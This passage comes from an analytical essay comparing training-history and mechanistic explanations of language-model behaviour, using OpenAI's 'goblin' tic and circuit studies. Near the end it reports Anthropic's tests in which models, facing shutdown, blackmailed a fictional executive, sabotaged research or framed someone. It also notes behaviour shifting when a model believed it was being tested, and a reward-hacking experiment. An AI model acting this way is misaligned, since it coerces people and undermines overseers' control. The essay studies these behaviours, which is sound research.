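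The investigators then examined reward-based training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This could explain goblins under the Nerdy instruction, but they also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often goblins were mentioned with and without the instruction during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the Nerdy reward applied only when the instruction was present. The company concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the instruction.

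It also described a loop that could have carried the habit further. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often in its practice answers. OpenAI then reuses some of these answers as examples for the model to imitate in a later stage of training, which makes it still more likely to mention creatures. When staff searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

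OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. For future training, it filtered creature words out of the data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore added a line to GPT-5.5's instructions in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reported that the line forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. This fix was applied after training, and OpenAI also published a command that lets users delete the line to allow such talk again.

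### How much the goblin evidence supports

The 66.7% figure is weaker evidence about training than it seems, because a model that had never received the Nerdy reward might also talk about goblins when told to be playful. We would expect mentions to cluster around that instruction whether or not training had strengthened the tendency. The fall in March is ambiguous for the same reason, since withdrawing the personality removed the instruction without changing GPT-5.4's weights. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it mentioned creatures more often without any Nerdy option, so the Nerdy instruction cannot have triggered those mentions.

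The audit of rewards found only a correlation. It compared different answers to the same task, and the ones with goblins may have scored well because they were funnier in general. But reward-based training makes every part of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not contribute to the score. If goblins tended to occur in high-scoring answers, training would promote them whether or not they raised the scores.

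The evidence about how the habit spread is weaker. The habit rose in parallel with and without the instruction, as it would if it had transferred, but another part of the training could have raised both rates. OpenAI found creature words in the reused answers but did not report how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 they caused. The investigation of rewards began with GPT-5.4, so the post does not establish that the same reward caused the first rise in GPT-5.1.

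A controlled retraining experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. OpenAI would start from one earlier version of the model and train it in four ways, preferably several times each, because runs differ by chance.

| | Reused answers keep their creature words | Reused answers have them filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward as it was** | Goblins can spread directly from the reward and through imitation | Goblins can spread only directly |
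| **Reward that gives creatures no advantage** | Goblins can come only from imitating older answers | Any remaining goblins have another source |

Measuring all four models without the Nerdy instruction would show how much each route contributed. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Its fix changed the reward and the data together, so even if goblins disappeared from later models, that alone would not show which change was responsible.

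The post also identifies no internal mechanism, and the training history that OpenAI describes is compatible with at least two. The model may have acquired one playful manner, which includes mentioning goblins and which many kinds of conversation bring out, or the word "goblin" may simply have become more likely in every context. Under the first hypothesis, goblins should be common in light-hearted conversations and rare in tax advice, while under the second, they should increase everywhere.

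### Can an incentive be found for anything?

Saphra accuses people who study finished models of telling just-so stories, but biologists have made the same accusation against people who explain traits by their history. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized colleagues who treated almost every feature of an organism as an adaptation, likening them to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who can find a purpose for everything. Gould and Lewontin compared such features to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Setting a dome on arches always creates spandrels, and the mosaics that fill them came afterwards, but they fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect created the spaces to hold them.

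Explanations by incentive run the same risk. Developers reward models for being helpful, accurate, brief, thorough and pleasant, often in the same training run. Someone can therefore explain flattery by the reward for pleasing users, and contradiction by the reward for accuracy. Both rewards exist, so finding one that fits a behaviour is weak evidence that it caused the behaviour. Kalai and colleagues use adaptive reasoning of this kind in their argument about grading, where they start from the fact that guessing improves scores and infer that models guess for that reason.

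OpenAI's explanation is better supported than most, because the company measured what the reward favoured instead of only inferring it from the goblins. But the investigators already knew which words they were looking for when they searched the rewards. A neutral reward would favour the creatures in about half of the datasets by chance. The post doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences, which readers would need to judge whether 76.2% is convincingly above half.

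Some traits are also by-products, so the question of what they were rewarded for has no good answer. Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward talk of goblins, which came along with playfulness. The selective neurons in the middle layers of a finished image classifier are also a by-product, left behind by an early stage of learning. These examples count against the habit of assuming that training must have rewarded whatever a model does. They don't count against explaining models by their history, since it took research on training to identify the by-product in both cases.

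### Running the training again

The obvious answer to Gould and Lewontin is that developers, unlike evolutionary biologists, can run the history again. The primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) calls retraining a network with a different objective, architecture or learning procedure fairly straightforward. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add that the whole learning process is observable in principle. Researchers can record every weight and activation at every step, which makes it unusually easy to repeat an experiment and check what happened.

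Training experiments can test adaptive explanations. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each level of selectivity, and their results refuted the explanation that networks have selective neurons because they help to recognize things, at least for the three architectures they tried. Experiments on language models can be small as well. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, on programming problems where it could get the full reward either by solving the problem or by exploiting the test. The training took 200 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, or about 51,000 attempts. The same study includes a goblin experiment whose test instructions contain the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

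A historical explanation also gains support when it correctly predicts something new. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar tube almost 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue about as long. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. In their AI example, researchers predicted, before running any experiment, that a language model would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. The first tests found no such effect, but later ones with better methods did. An explanation that cites an incentive identified only after the failure has not passed this kind of test.

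Rerunning training has limits, however. A frontier model is too expensive to train four times to study a verbal tic. Researchers can use small models instead, but then they have to assume that the large one would respond in the same way, which is least certain for habits that first appeared in large models. A rerun also doesn't show whether the reward favored a habit directly or produced it as a by-product. If goblins disappear when the Nerdy reward is removed, the reward caused them, but researchers would need another run, with a reward for playfulness that doesn't favor creatures, to find out whether playfulness would have produced them anyway.

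Even a perfect rerun of training may not show exactly why a particular model failed. Biderman and colleagues note that "which training examples caused this behaviour?" can mean either which examples tend to matter when the data is shuffled and the model retrained, or how each example affected this particular model in its actual training run. The answers differ because examples seen later in training have more influence. Retraining is the natural way to learn what a kind of training tends to produce, but someone harmed by one model wants to know about that model, which was trained once, on data in one order.

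Outsiders face a more basic difficulty, which is getting access to the training history. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely provide checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Only OpenAI has the Nerdy reward, the practice answers and the data for GPT-5.5. Other researchers can train a small model to talk about goblins, but they can't check whether OpenAI's reward taught GPT-5.4 to do it.

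## The view that internal mechanism comes first

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can study how it works without a record of its training. One could treat that study as a substitute for the missing history. The stronger view is that training explains only how the model came to exist, while its internal mechanism explains what it does.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, come close to this view. They hold that no one can infer a language model's abilities from its training objective. A model could predict the next word of a proof by repeating one it has memorized or by working through the steps, and the objective is the same in both cases. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle what a model can do by restating its behavior in terms of prediction or matrix multiplication. An example is the common criticism that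 a language model merely predicts the next word.

### The screening-off argument

A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Philosophers say that the air pressure screens off the barometer reading. A model's weights screen off its training history in the same way. If the surrounding software stays the same, including the way it picks each word from the model's probabilities, then

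P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input)

The left side is the probability of an output given the weights, the input and a full record of training. The right side leaves out the record. The two are equal because training affects the output only through the weights. The input includes everything the model receives, such as hidden instructions and earlier messages. If two developers arrived at the same weights by different routes, their models would be equally likely to give any particular answer to the same input. The same would be true of a model whose weights were random numbers that happened to match theirs.

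In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat a neural network as a deterministic function, one that always produces the same probabilities from the same input. They distinguish this model from the software system around it, which picks the words and may also call a search engine or combine several models. A circuit-level account explains the model but may explain little about a system with many other parts.

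The argument succeeds for questions about what a particular model will do. Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same recipe but different random starting weights, and eight guess when they lack a fact while two decline. Someone who knows only the recipe should give a model from this batch an 80% chance of being one that guesses. But anyone who has the model can run it on a few hundred questions and disregard that estimate if it nearly always declines.

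The argument fails when the question is why the model has these weights, because the equation takes the weights as given. Training history affects which weights a model ends up with. For example, penalizing wrong answers in training makes weights that produce refusals more likely.

The weights screen off the circuit-level account as well as the training history. Someone who can run the model on an input doesn't need a description of its circuits to predict the output. A defender could reply that explaining is more than predicting. Millière and Buckner say that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one enormous function, would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. That seems right, but it also means that history can't be dismissed for adding nothing to the prediction. The remaining argument for putting mechanism first is that circuits help produce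 the answer now, while training had its effect earlier.

Knowing a circuit, as researchers usually describe it, also does not make training history redundant for prediction. That would require knowing the full weights. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name circuit helps explain why it answered rather than declining, but knowing which papers were famous in its training text would help predict the title it gave.

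### Different runs and untried inputs

A better reason to study the mechanism is that the same data and rewards can produce different models. Biderman and colleagues, who want researchers to study training, cite some of the evidence. Near the point where an ability first appears, chance differences between training runs can produce clusters of models that handle new inputs differently, and other researchers have matched such clusters to different internal mechanisms. An account of the data and rewards is the same for all these models, so it can't explain why one fails where another succeeds. Adding the random starting weights would explain very little until someone showed what difference they made inside the network.

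Knowing the mechanism should also help researchers predict failures on untested inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. They mention image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Such a classifier might do well on test photographs taken by anglers, but someone who knew that it relied on fingers would expect it to miss fish photographed under water, and perhaps to find a fish in a picture of an empty hand.

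Millière and Buckner describe a similar problem with tests of language models. In one study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether the reader can tell that a character believes something false. In another study, small changes to the stories made language models do much worse. Good scores on the original stories could have come from a general method or from something closer to recall. If researchers had known which of these the model used, they would have known what to expect from the altered stories. A good score on a familiar test leaves the same uncertainty about newer models.

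Researchers can also make such predictions without knowing the mechanism. McCoy and colleagues, for example, predicted GPT-4's errors with rare ciphers from facts about its training. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting behaviour in unseen situations among the aims of their field, but say the field is still far from achieving most of them. So far, this argument rests more on what circuit-level accounts could predict than on a record of successful forecasts.

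### What a claim about components has to show

Much of the research on circuits in language models concerns sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". Researchers attribute this ability mainly to attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads, called name movers, pick out the right name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

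Finding the name in a head's activations is not enough to show that the head does this. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on earlier work, say a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model performs worse without that information, and inserting the pattern elsewhere can make the model mistake an input for one with the property.

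To test the last two requirements, researchers have to intervene on the model. In ablation, they switch a component off. In activation patching, they replace its activation with the one it had on another input. For example, they run the model on the sentence above but give one head the activation it had on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". If this makes the model more likely to answer "John", that head carries information that affects the choice of name.

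These experiments show that a component influences the output. A constitutive claim is the stronger claim that the component's activity is part of what it is to name the right person. In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test for such claims, called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Baumgartner and Casini report that he used the test to exclude things that merely accompany a phenomenon. For instance, blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase doesn't stop them performing the task.

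In a language model, ablation and patching test whether a part, such as an attention head, affects the model's behavior. To test whether a change in behavior also affects the head, researchers swap the names in the input sentence so that the model has to do something different, and record whether the head's activity changes.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that this other direction is impossible on Craver's own terms. Craver required ideal interventions, which change one thing and affect others only through it. But a whole's behaviour cannot change unless some part of it changes, so any intervention on the whole also acts directly on its parts. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, calls such interventions "fat-handed". When researchers swap the names, the new sentence changes the heads, and those changes are part of the model's new behaviour.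 The model's shift towards "John" does not happen first and then cause the changes in the heads.

The objection changes what researchers may conclude from recording a head while they vary the sentence. The recording shows that the sentence affects the head, which is an ordinary causal fact. The objection does not affect ablation and patching, since Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that interventions on parts may be possible. Kistler thinks that all the relevant experiments give ordinary causal information. On his account, scientists build a separate causal model for each candidate part, then merge these models using what they know about the variables and where and when things happen. This should be easier for neural networks than for brains, because the architecture already specifies which heads belong to which layer and what feeds into what.

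### Matched experiments

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 by describing a phenomenon by its input and output, which an experimenter can control and observe separately. Their criterion, matched interlevel experiments, consists of three experiments and a condition that links them. The table applies each of these to the sentence about John and Mary.

| Requirement | Test on a name-mover head |
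|---|---|
| Inhibiting the component while the process runs changes the output | Give the model the sentence and ablate the head; the preference for "Mary" falls |
| Stimulating the component produces the output | Give the model a sentence that doesn't favour "Mary" and patch in the head's activation from the original; the model now favours "Mary" |
| The component is active when the process runs normally | Run the original sentence without interfering; the head copies "Mary" |
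| The component's activity is similar in kind and strength across the experiments | Use activations within the range that the head shows on ordinary text |

The matching condition is a useful safeguard in neural network research, because a strong enough intervention on a feature can change the output even if the feature never does so in ordinary use. The tests of the familiar-name circuit do not clearly satisfy this condition, because they needed unusually strong interventions.

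Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new criterion loses much of the old one's value. Passing the tests is supposed to show that something is a component, but failing them doesn't show that it isn't. A critic could therefore no longer use them to exclude blood flow, or an attention head wrongly included in a circuit.

They also find it unclear what Craver and colleagues mean by saying that a component lies causally between input and output. If it only has to lie on some causal path between them, it is enough to record its normal activity and perform one of the two interventions, and the matching condition is unnecessary. If an influence must actually pass through it on some occasion, even the full set of tests is not enough. Their counterexample is a component that responds to the input under one condition and affects the output only under others.

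An attention head might respond to names only in English text and affect the model's answer only in French text, where other words sometimes activate it. If researchers recorded it in English and intervened on it in French, it would pass both tests, although it never carries a name from the question to the answer. To rule this out, Baumgartner and Casini would keep the background conditions constant, block the routes that bypass the head, and see whether changing the input still changes the output. Researchers on language models use a similar technique called path patching, in which they alter one component, let the change travel only through chosen later components, and measure its effect on the output.

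Parts that never vary raise another difficulty. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, as a component of the mechanism even though pedalling doesn't affect it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity and road friction would then qualify too, unless the theory admits only parts of the bicycle, a restriction the new theory has dropped. A network can likewise depend on a component whose activity is the same for every input sentence, but it also depends on the electricity supply, which nobody would include in a circuit.

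Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, which uses the impossibility of ideal interventions on the whole to define its components. They are a smallest set of parts such that anything that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one of them, however many further causes researchers examine. Someone who proposed a set of heads for the John and Mary task would look for a change that alters the model's preference but leaves every head in the set unchanged. Finding one would refute the proposal, and a long, unsuccessful search would support it. The theory allows a phenomenon to have more than one such set.

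### Two components that do the same job

Ablation can give the wrong answer when a network has a spare component. Suppose a model names the right person as long as either attention head A or head B works. The two heads might both copy the name every time, or B might become active only when A fails.

| | Both heads always work | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing ablated** | "Mary" | "Mary" |
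| **A ablated** | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| **B ablated** | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| **Both ablated** | No preference | No preference |
| **B's activity when nothing is ablated** | Copies the name | Silent |

Researchers who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the model can't do the task without at least one of them. Removing both reveals the mistake but doesn't distinguish the two arrangements. To tell them apart, researchers also need to record B's activity while the model works normally.

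Craver, Glennan and Povich give the example of the kidneys. Each kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone, so removing one has no effect, yet both are components. The reasoning that excluded blood flow would exclude both kidneys too. This is why Craver and colleagues don't treat an ablation that has no effect as proof of irrelevance. Baumgartner and Casini's theory counts both kidneys as components, since each belongs to some smallest set, though possibly not the same one.

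Researchers can try to remedy this by removing components in combination, but the number of tests grows quickly. A network with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Patching individual heads doesn't avoid the problem either, because the head that researchers leave alone may still supply the right name. Leavitt and Morcos distrusted ablation as a test of selective neurons for the same reason.

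### How long a circuit lasts

A circuit-level explanation of a model's behavior is more useful if it still holds after further training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations do, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 saved checkpoints per model. They searched for circuits in models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, on the John and Mary task and three other simple tasks.

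For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that used at most 5% of the model's connections and kept at least 80% of its performance on the task. To test a circuit, they gave the model a normal sentence but replaced the activity on every connection outside the circuit with activity from an altered sentence. If the model still gave the right answer, the circuit was faithful, meaning it could account for the behaviour on its own.

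Individual heads did not always keep their roles during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion pieces of training text and suddenly stopped being one after about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head, which helps continue sequences such as days of the week, lost its role near the end of training, just as another head took it on. The model's performance stayed roughly the same. Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that the network repairs itself by shifting work between heads, but did not establish how.

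The procedure was much more stable. The researchers reconstructed it from the finished 160-million-weight model. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name. The researchers then examined the checkpoints saved since the circuit first formed, as well as larger models. In each, they compared the effect of disabling the heads responsible for each step with the effect of disabling everything that could have influenced that step. The heads they had identified generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and those that produce the answer accounted for more than 70%. The procedure was also similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, though the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used.

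These results favour accounts that describe a procedure over those that name particular heads. But the rest of the effect, up to half for some steps, comes from components that the account leaves out. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow more varied procedures.

The results also give some support to the rival view. The Pythia models share their architecture and training data, and the name movers emerged at similar points in models of very different sizes, after 2 to 8 billion pieces of text. If the same training produces a similar procedure at a similar time, knowing the training should help researchers predict the mechanism, at least for simple tasks.

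### How many circuits fit one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this in networks small enough to check the possibilities exhaustively. They trained one to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

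The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues removed every possible selection of neurons and connections and tested what was left. They found 85 circuits, each of which computed the function perfectly on its own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

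They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two candidate procedures and then looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as the procedures required. Both passed the test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Preferring the simplest circuit also failed to narrow the explanations to one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

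The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different parts of the network, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only slightly. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it can do the job, and the complete network may do it differently. If the network has redundant components, several circuits could pass the test because the network has several ways to reach the answer. But these points do not explain why two different procedures both passed the intervention test, which was run on the complete network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from their tiny networks, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears at larger scale should show why.

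Features in language models raise a related difficulty. Researchers often find these features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features. This randomness comes from the researchers' tool, so the features can vary even when the language model stays the same. Mechanisms that differ between training runs are a reason to look inside each model, but variation from the tool is a reason to be cautious about what one finds there.

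### Does there have to be one true mechanism?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition. Researchers worry that a sparse autoencoder finds finer or coarser features depending on how they set it up. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms in biology contain smaller mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat a nerve cell's firing as one step in a larger process or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only true one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, which may depend on whether the aim is to control outputs or detect deception.

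This reply works well for the shifting heads in Pythia. "Head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" was true for only part of the training, while "some heads find the name that has not appeared twice and copy it" stayed true for much longer. A more abstract account can therefore cover more checkpoints and more models, but it is less useful for editing a model because it doesn't identify which head to change. The most abstract account would be "the model names the person who received the drink", which describes the behaviour without even sketching a mechanism.

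Abstraction helps less with the results on "exclusive or", where the competing accounts included different procedures at the same level of detail. Moving from neurons to procedures therefore did not settle which procedure was right. Explanations in terms of ion channels and nerve cells are compatible because one helps explain the other, but two different sequences of logical steps in the same neurons are not related in that way.

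Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less willing to give up the idea that there is a right explanation. They hold that a network that has learned to generalize contains a structure for researchers to find, and that only one idealized explanation describes its behaviour in terms of this structure. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so producing the same outputs is not enough. This definition would exclude circuits that work only when researchers remove the rest of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on how that person will use it, since a safety guarantee requires more precision than a rough adjustment.

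An explanation may not always need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a network made the same predictions for every input and every intervention, choosing between them would make no practical difference. Such complete agreement may be possible for "exclusive or", which has only four combinations of inputs apart from the noise added in training. For a language model, rival accounts that fit all the existing tests may still make different predictions about a sentence that nobody has tried, and the mechanism seemed worth finding because it might predict such cases.

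Researchers can look for those sentences deliberately. On the original sentence, a model that copies the name that appears only once gives the same answer as a model that copies the name that isn't the giver's. In "When John and Mary went to the store with Mary's dog, John gave a drink to", both names appear twice, so the first model has no basis for choosing between them, while the second still answers "Mary".

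## Where the two accounts can conflict or correct each other

If a reward taught a model to threaten people, whatever produces the threats should be absent from the network before the rewarded training and present after it, which researchers can check. Once the weights are known, the training history adds nothing to a prediction of the model's answers, but the weights are also evidence about that history. A finding about a model's internal mechanism can therefore count against a claim about its training history, even though the two answer different questions. Blackmail by Claude models in fictional tests is a good case for seeing how much such a finding counts, because Anthropic has published explanations of the blackmail by training history and by internal mechanism.

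### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI that read and sent email for an invented company. The emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle, was having an affair and was about to shut Alex down and replace it. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, which the company no longer put first and the replacement would not put first either. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80.

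The researchers varied the story to find the triggers. When they kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 79% to 25% and GPT-4.1's from 80% to about zero. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed him. These comparisons are good evidence about what triggered the blackmail, but they don't explain why the models were disposed to respond to a threat this way.

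The rates also reflect how the researchers wrote the story. They ruled out honest alternatives, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. They also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

To check whether the models were just playing along with an obvious test, the researchers told Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence that the models were not just playing along, but it is weak because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

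### Three rival histories

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated how Anthropic's training had produced this disposition in the Claude 4 models. They started with three hypotheses:

- **Mistaken reward.** The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- **Bad generalization.** Claude had carried over a bad habit from other training, such as training to perform tasks well.
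- **Reversion.** The safety training had a gap, and in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in such a story.

They now consider reversion largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, and hardly any of it involved tools such as an email account. According to this explanation, the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it accordingly.

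Some of their evidence comes from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Safety training had shaped a character named Claude, so using another name may have weakened the effect of that training. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the name was Claude, so detachment from the character can't be the whole explanation.

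Other evidence comes from changing the training data. The researchers trained a base model further on 14 million pieces of text, all fiction about AIs that behave well. They then gave it a short round of ordinary chat training and compared it with a copy of the base model that had received only the chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on fiction can therefore influence a model's behaviour even after chat training.

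The researchers also tested whether safety training without tools had failed to carry over to settings with them. They added tool descriptions to the training conversations but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were no help with those requests, yet the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster. The effect was small but consistent with a failure to carry over.

The main evidence against the other two hypotheses comes from reward-based training. Kutasov and colleagues gave this training to several versions of a smaller Claude model, some of which had already been trained on documents about good behaviour. The versions that behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterwards, and even the version that had not been trained on the documents improved. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, adds that a scaled-down run of the later training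 lowered the rate of misbehaviour slightly before the rate levelled off. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail by mistake, the rate should have gone up.

This is fairly good evidence against a mistaken reward in the safety training. It is much weaker evidence against bad generalization, because the researchers ran the reward-based training only on material aimed at harmlessness. A habit that Claude 4 had picked up from rewards for, say, coding could not show up in a run that left those rewards out. The shorter account does not list bad generalization separately. It lists only misaligned rewards and a pretrained behaviour that later training failed to discourage, as alternatives.

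### What the repairs changed

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour. The first four rows of the table give Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The last row gives the rate of blackmail alone, in experimental models.

| Added training | Amount of text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
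| Examples of refusing a similar temptation | 30 million pieces | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the replies also discuss values and ethics | About 30 million | 22% | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about good AIs | A large dataset | 65% | 19% |

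The constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

The small improvement in the first row is a problem for a simple version of the reversion hypothesis. If Claude misbehaved only because it had never seen the right action in such a setting, about 10,000 examples of it should have helped a great deal. Adding reasons to the replies helped far more. The model always refuses in both datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from something else in the replies, and the safety training lacked more than demonstrations of refusing.

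The row about advice supports the same conclusion, because in those conversations the user has the dilemma and Claude only comments on it. For this dataset, the researchers had Claude draft replies and then rewrite them to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

Training on near copies of a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such copies, almost never blackmails anyone in the test. But it misbehaves far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training, so its low blackmail rate alone doesn't show that the problem was solved.

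### From a repair back to a cause

Training Claude on stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail regardless of what caused it, just as a dehumidifier dries a damp room whether the water came from a leaking roof or wet laundry.

*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post, makes this objection to Anthropic's social media announcement of the research. The announcement traced the blackmail to internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. In the discussion below the post, its author offers two other histories that fit the same results. Claude may have read many stories in which people blackmail people, and cast itself as the disgruntled employee. The plot invites this, since readers expect a detail like an affair revealed in the emails to matter later. Or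 reward-based training may have given Claude a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, large numbers of stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency.

One reply is that why Claude blackmailed people and how to stop it are separate questions. The story experiment shows that expectations from pretraining still affect behaviour after ordinary later training, which makes them a plausible cause of the blackmail. The fact that a different remedy works better doesn't count against this, because pretraining could be "the cause but not the correct fix". Both the reply and the objection seem right. The experiment makes the general claim about pretraining more likely but leaves the specific claim about evil AIs almost untested.

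In the experiment, the added documents and stories explain why one model blackmailed people in 19% of trials rather than 65%. Explaining why Claude 4 blackmailed people often rather than hardly ever requires identifying something in the training it actually had. A repair answers that question directly only if it removes the suspected factor and changes nothing else. Adding good stories doesn't meet this condition, because it counteracts the bad stories without removing them.

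A more direct test would pretrain several small models on slightly different text, leaving out fiction about rebellious AIs for one, fiction about human blackmailers for another, and both for a third. If removing the rebellious AIs made little difference and removing the human blackmailers made a large one, Anthropic's announcement would be wrong, though the explanation by reversion to pretraining would still be right. A test that takes less compute would add stories about people who stay decent under pressure and compare their effect with that of stories about decent AIs. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of their stories matters. They wrote many of them to show an AI coping well psychologically, but allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

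### "Desperation" inside the model

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the internal account. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each one. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. These vectors respond to more than emotional words. When the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking was increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so, though only the number in the message had changed.

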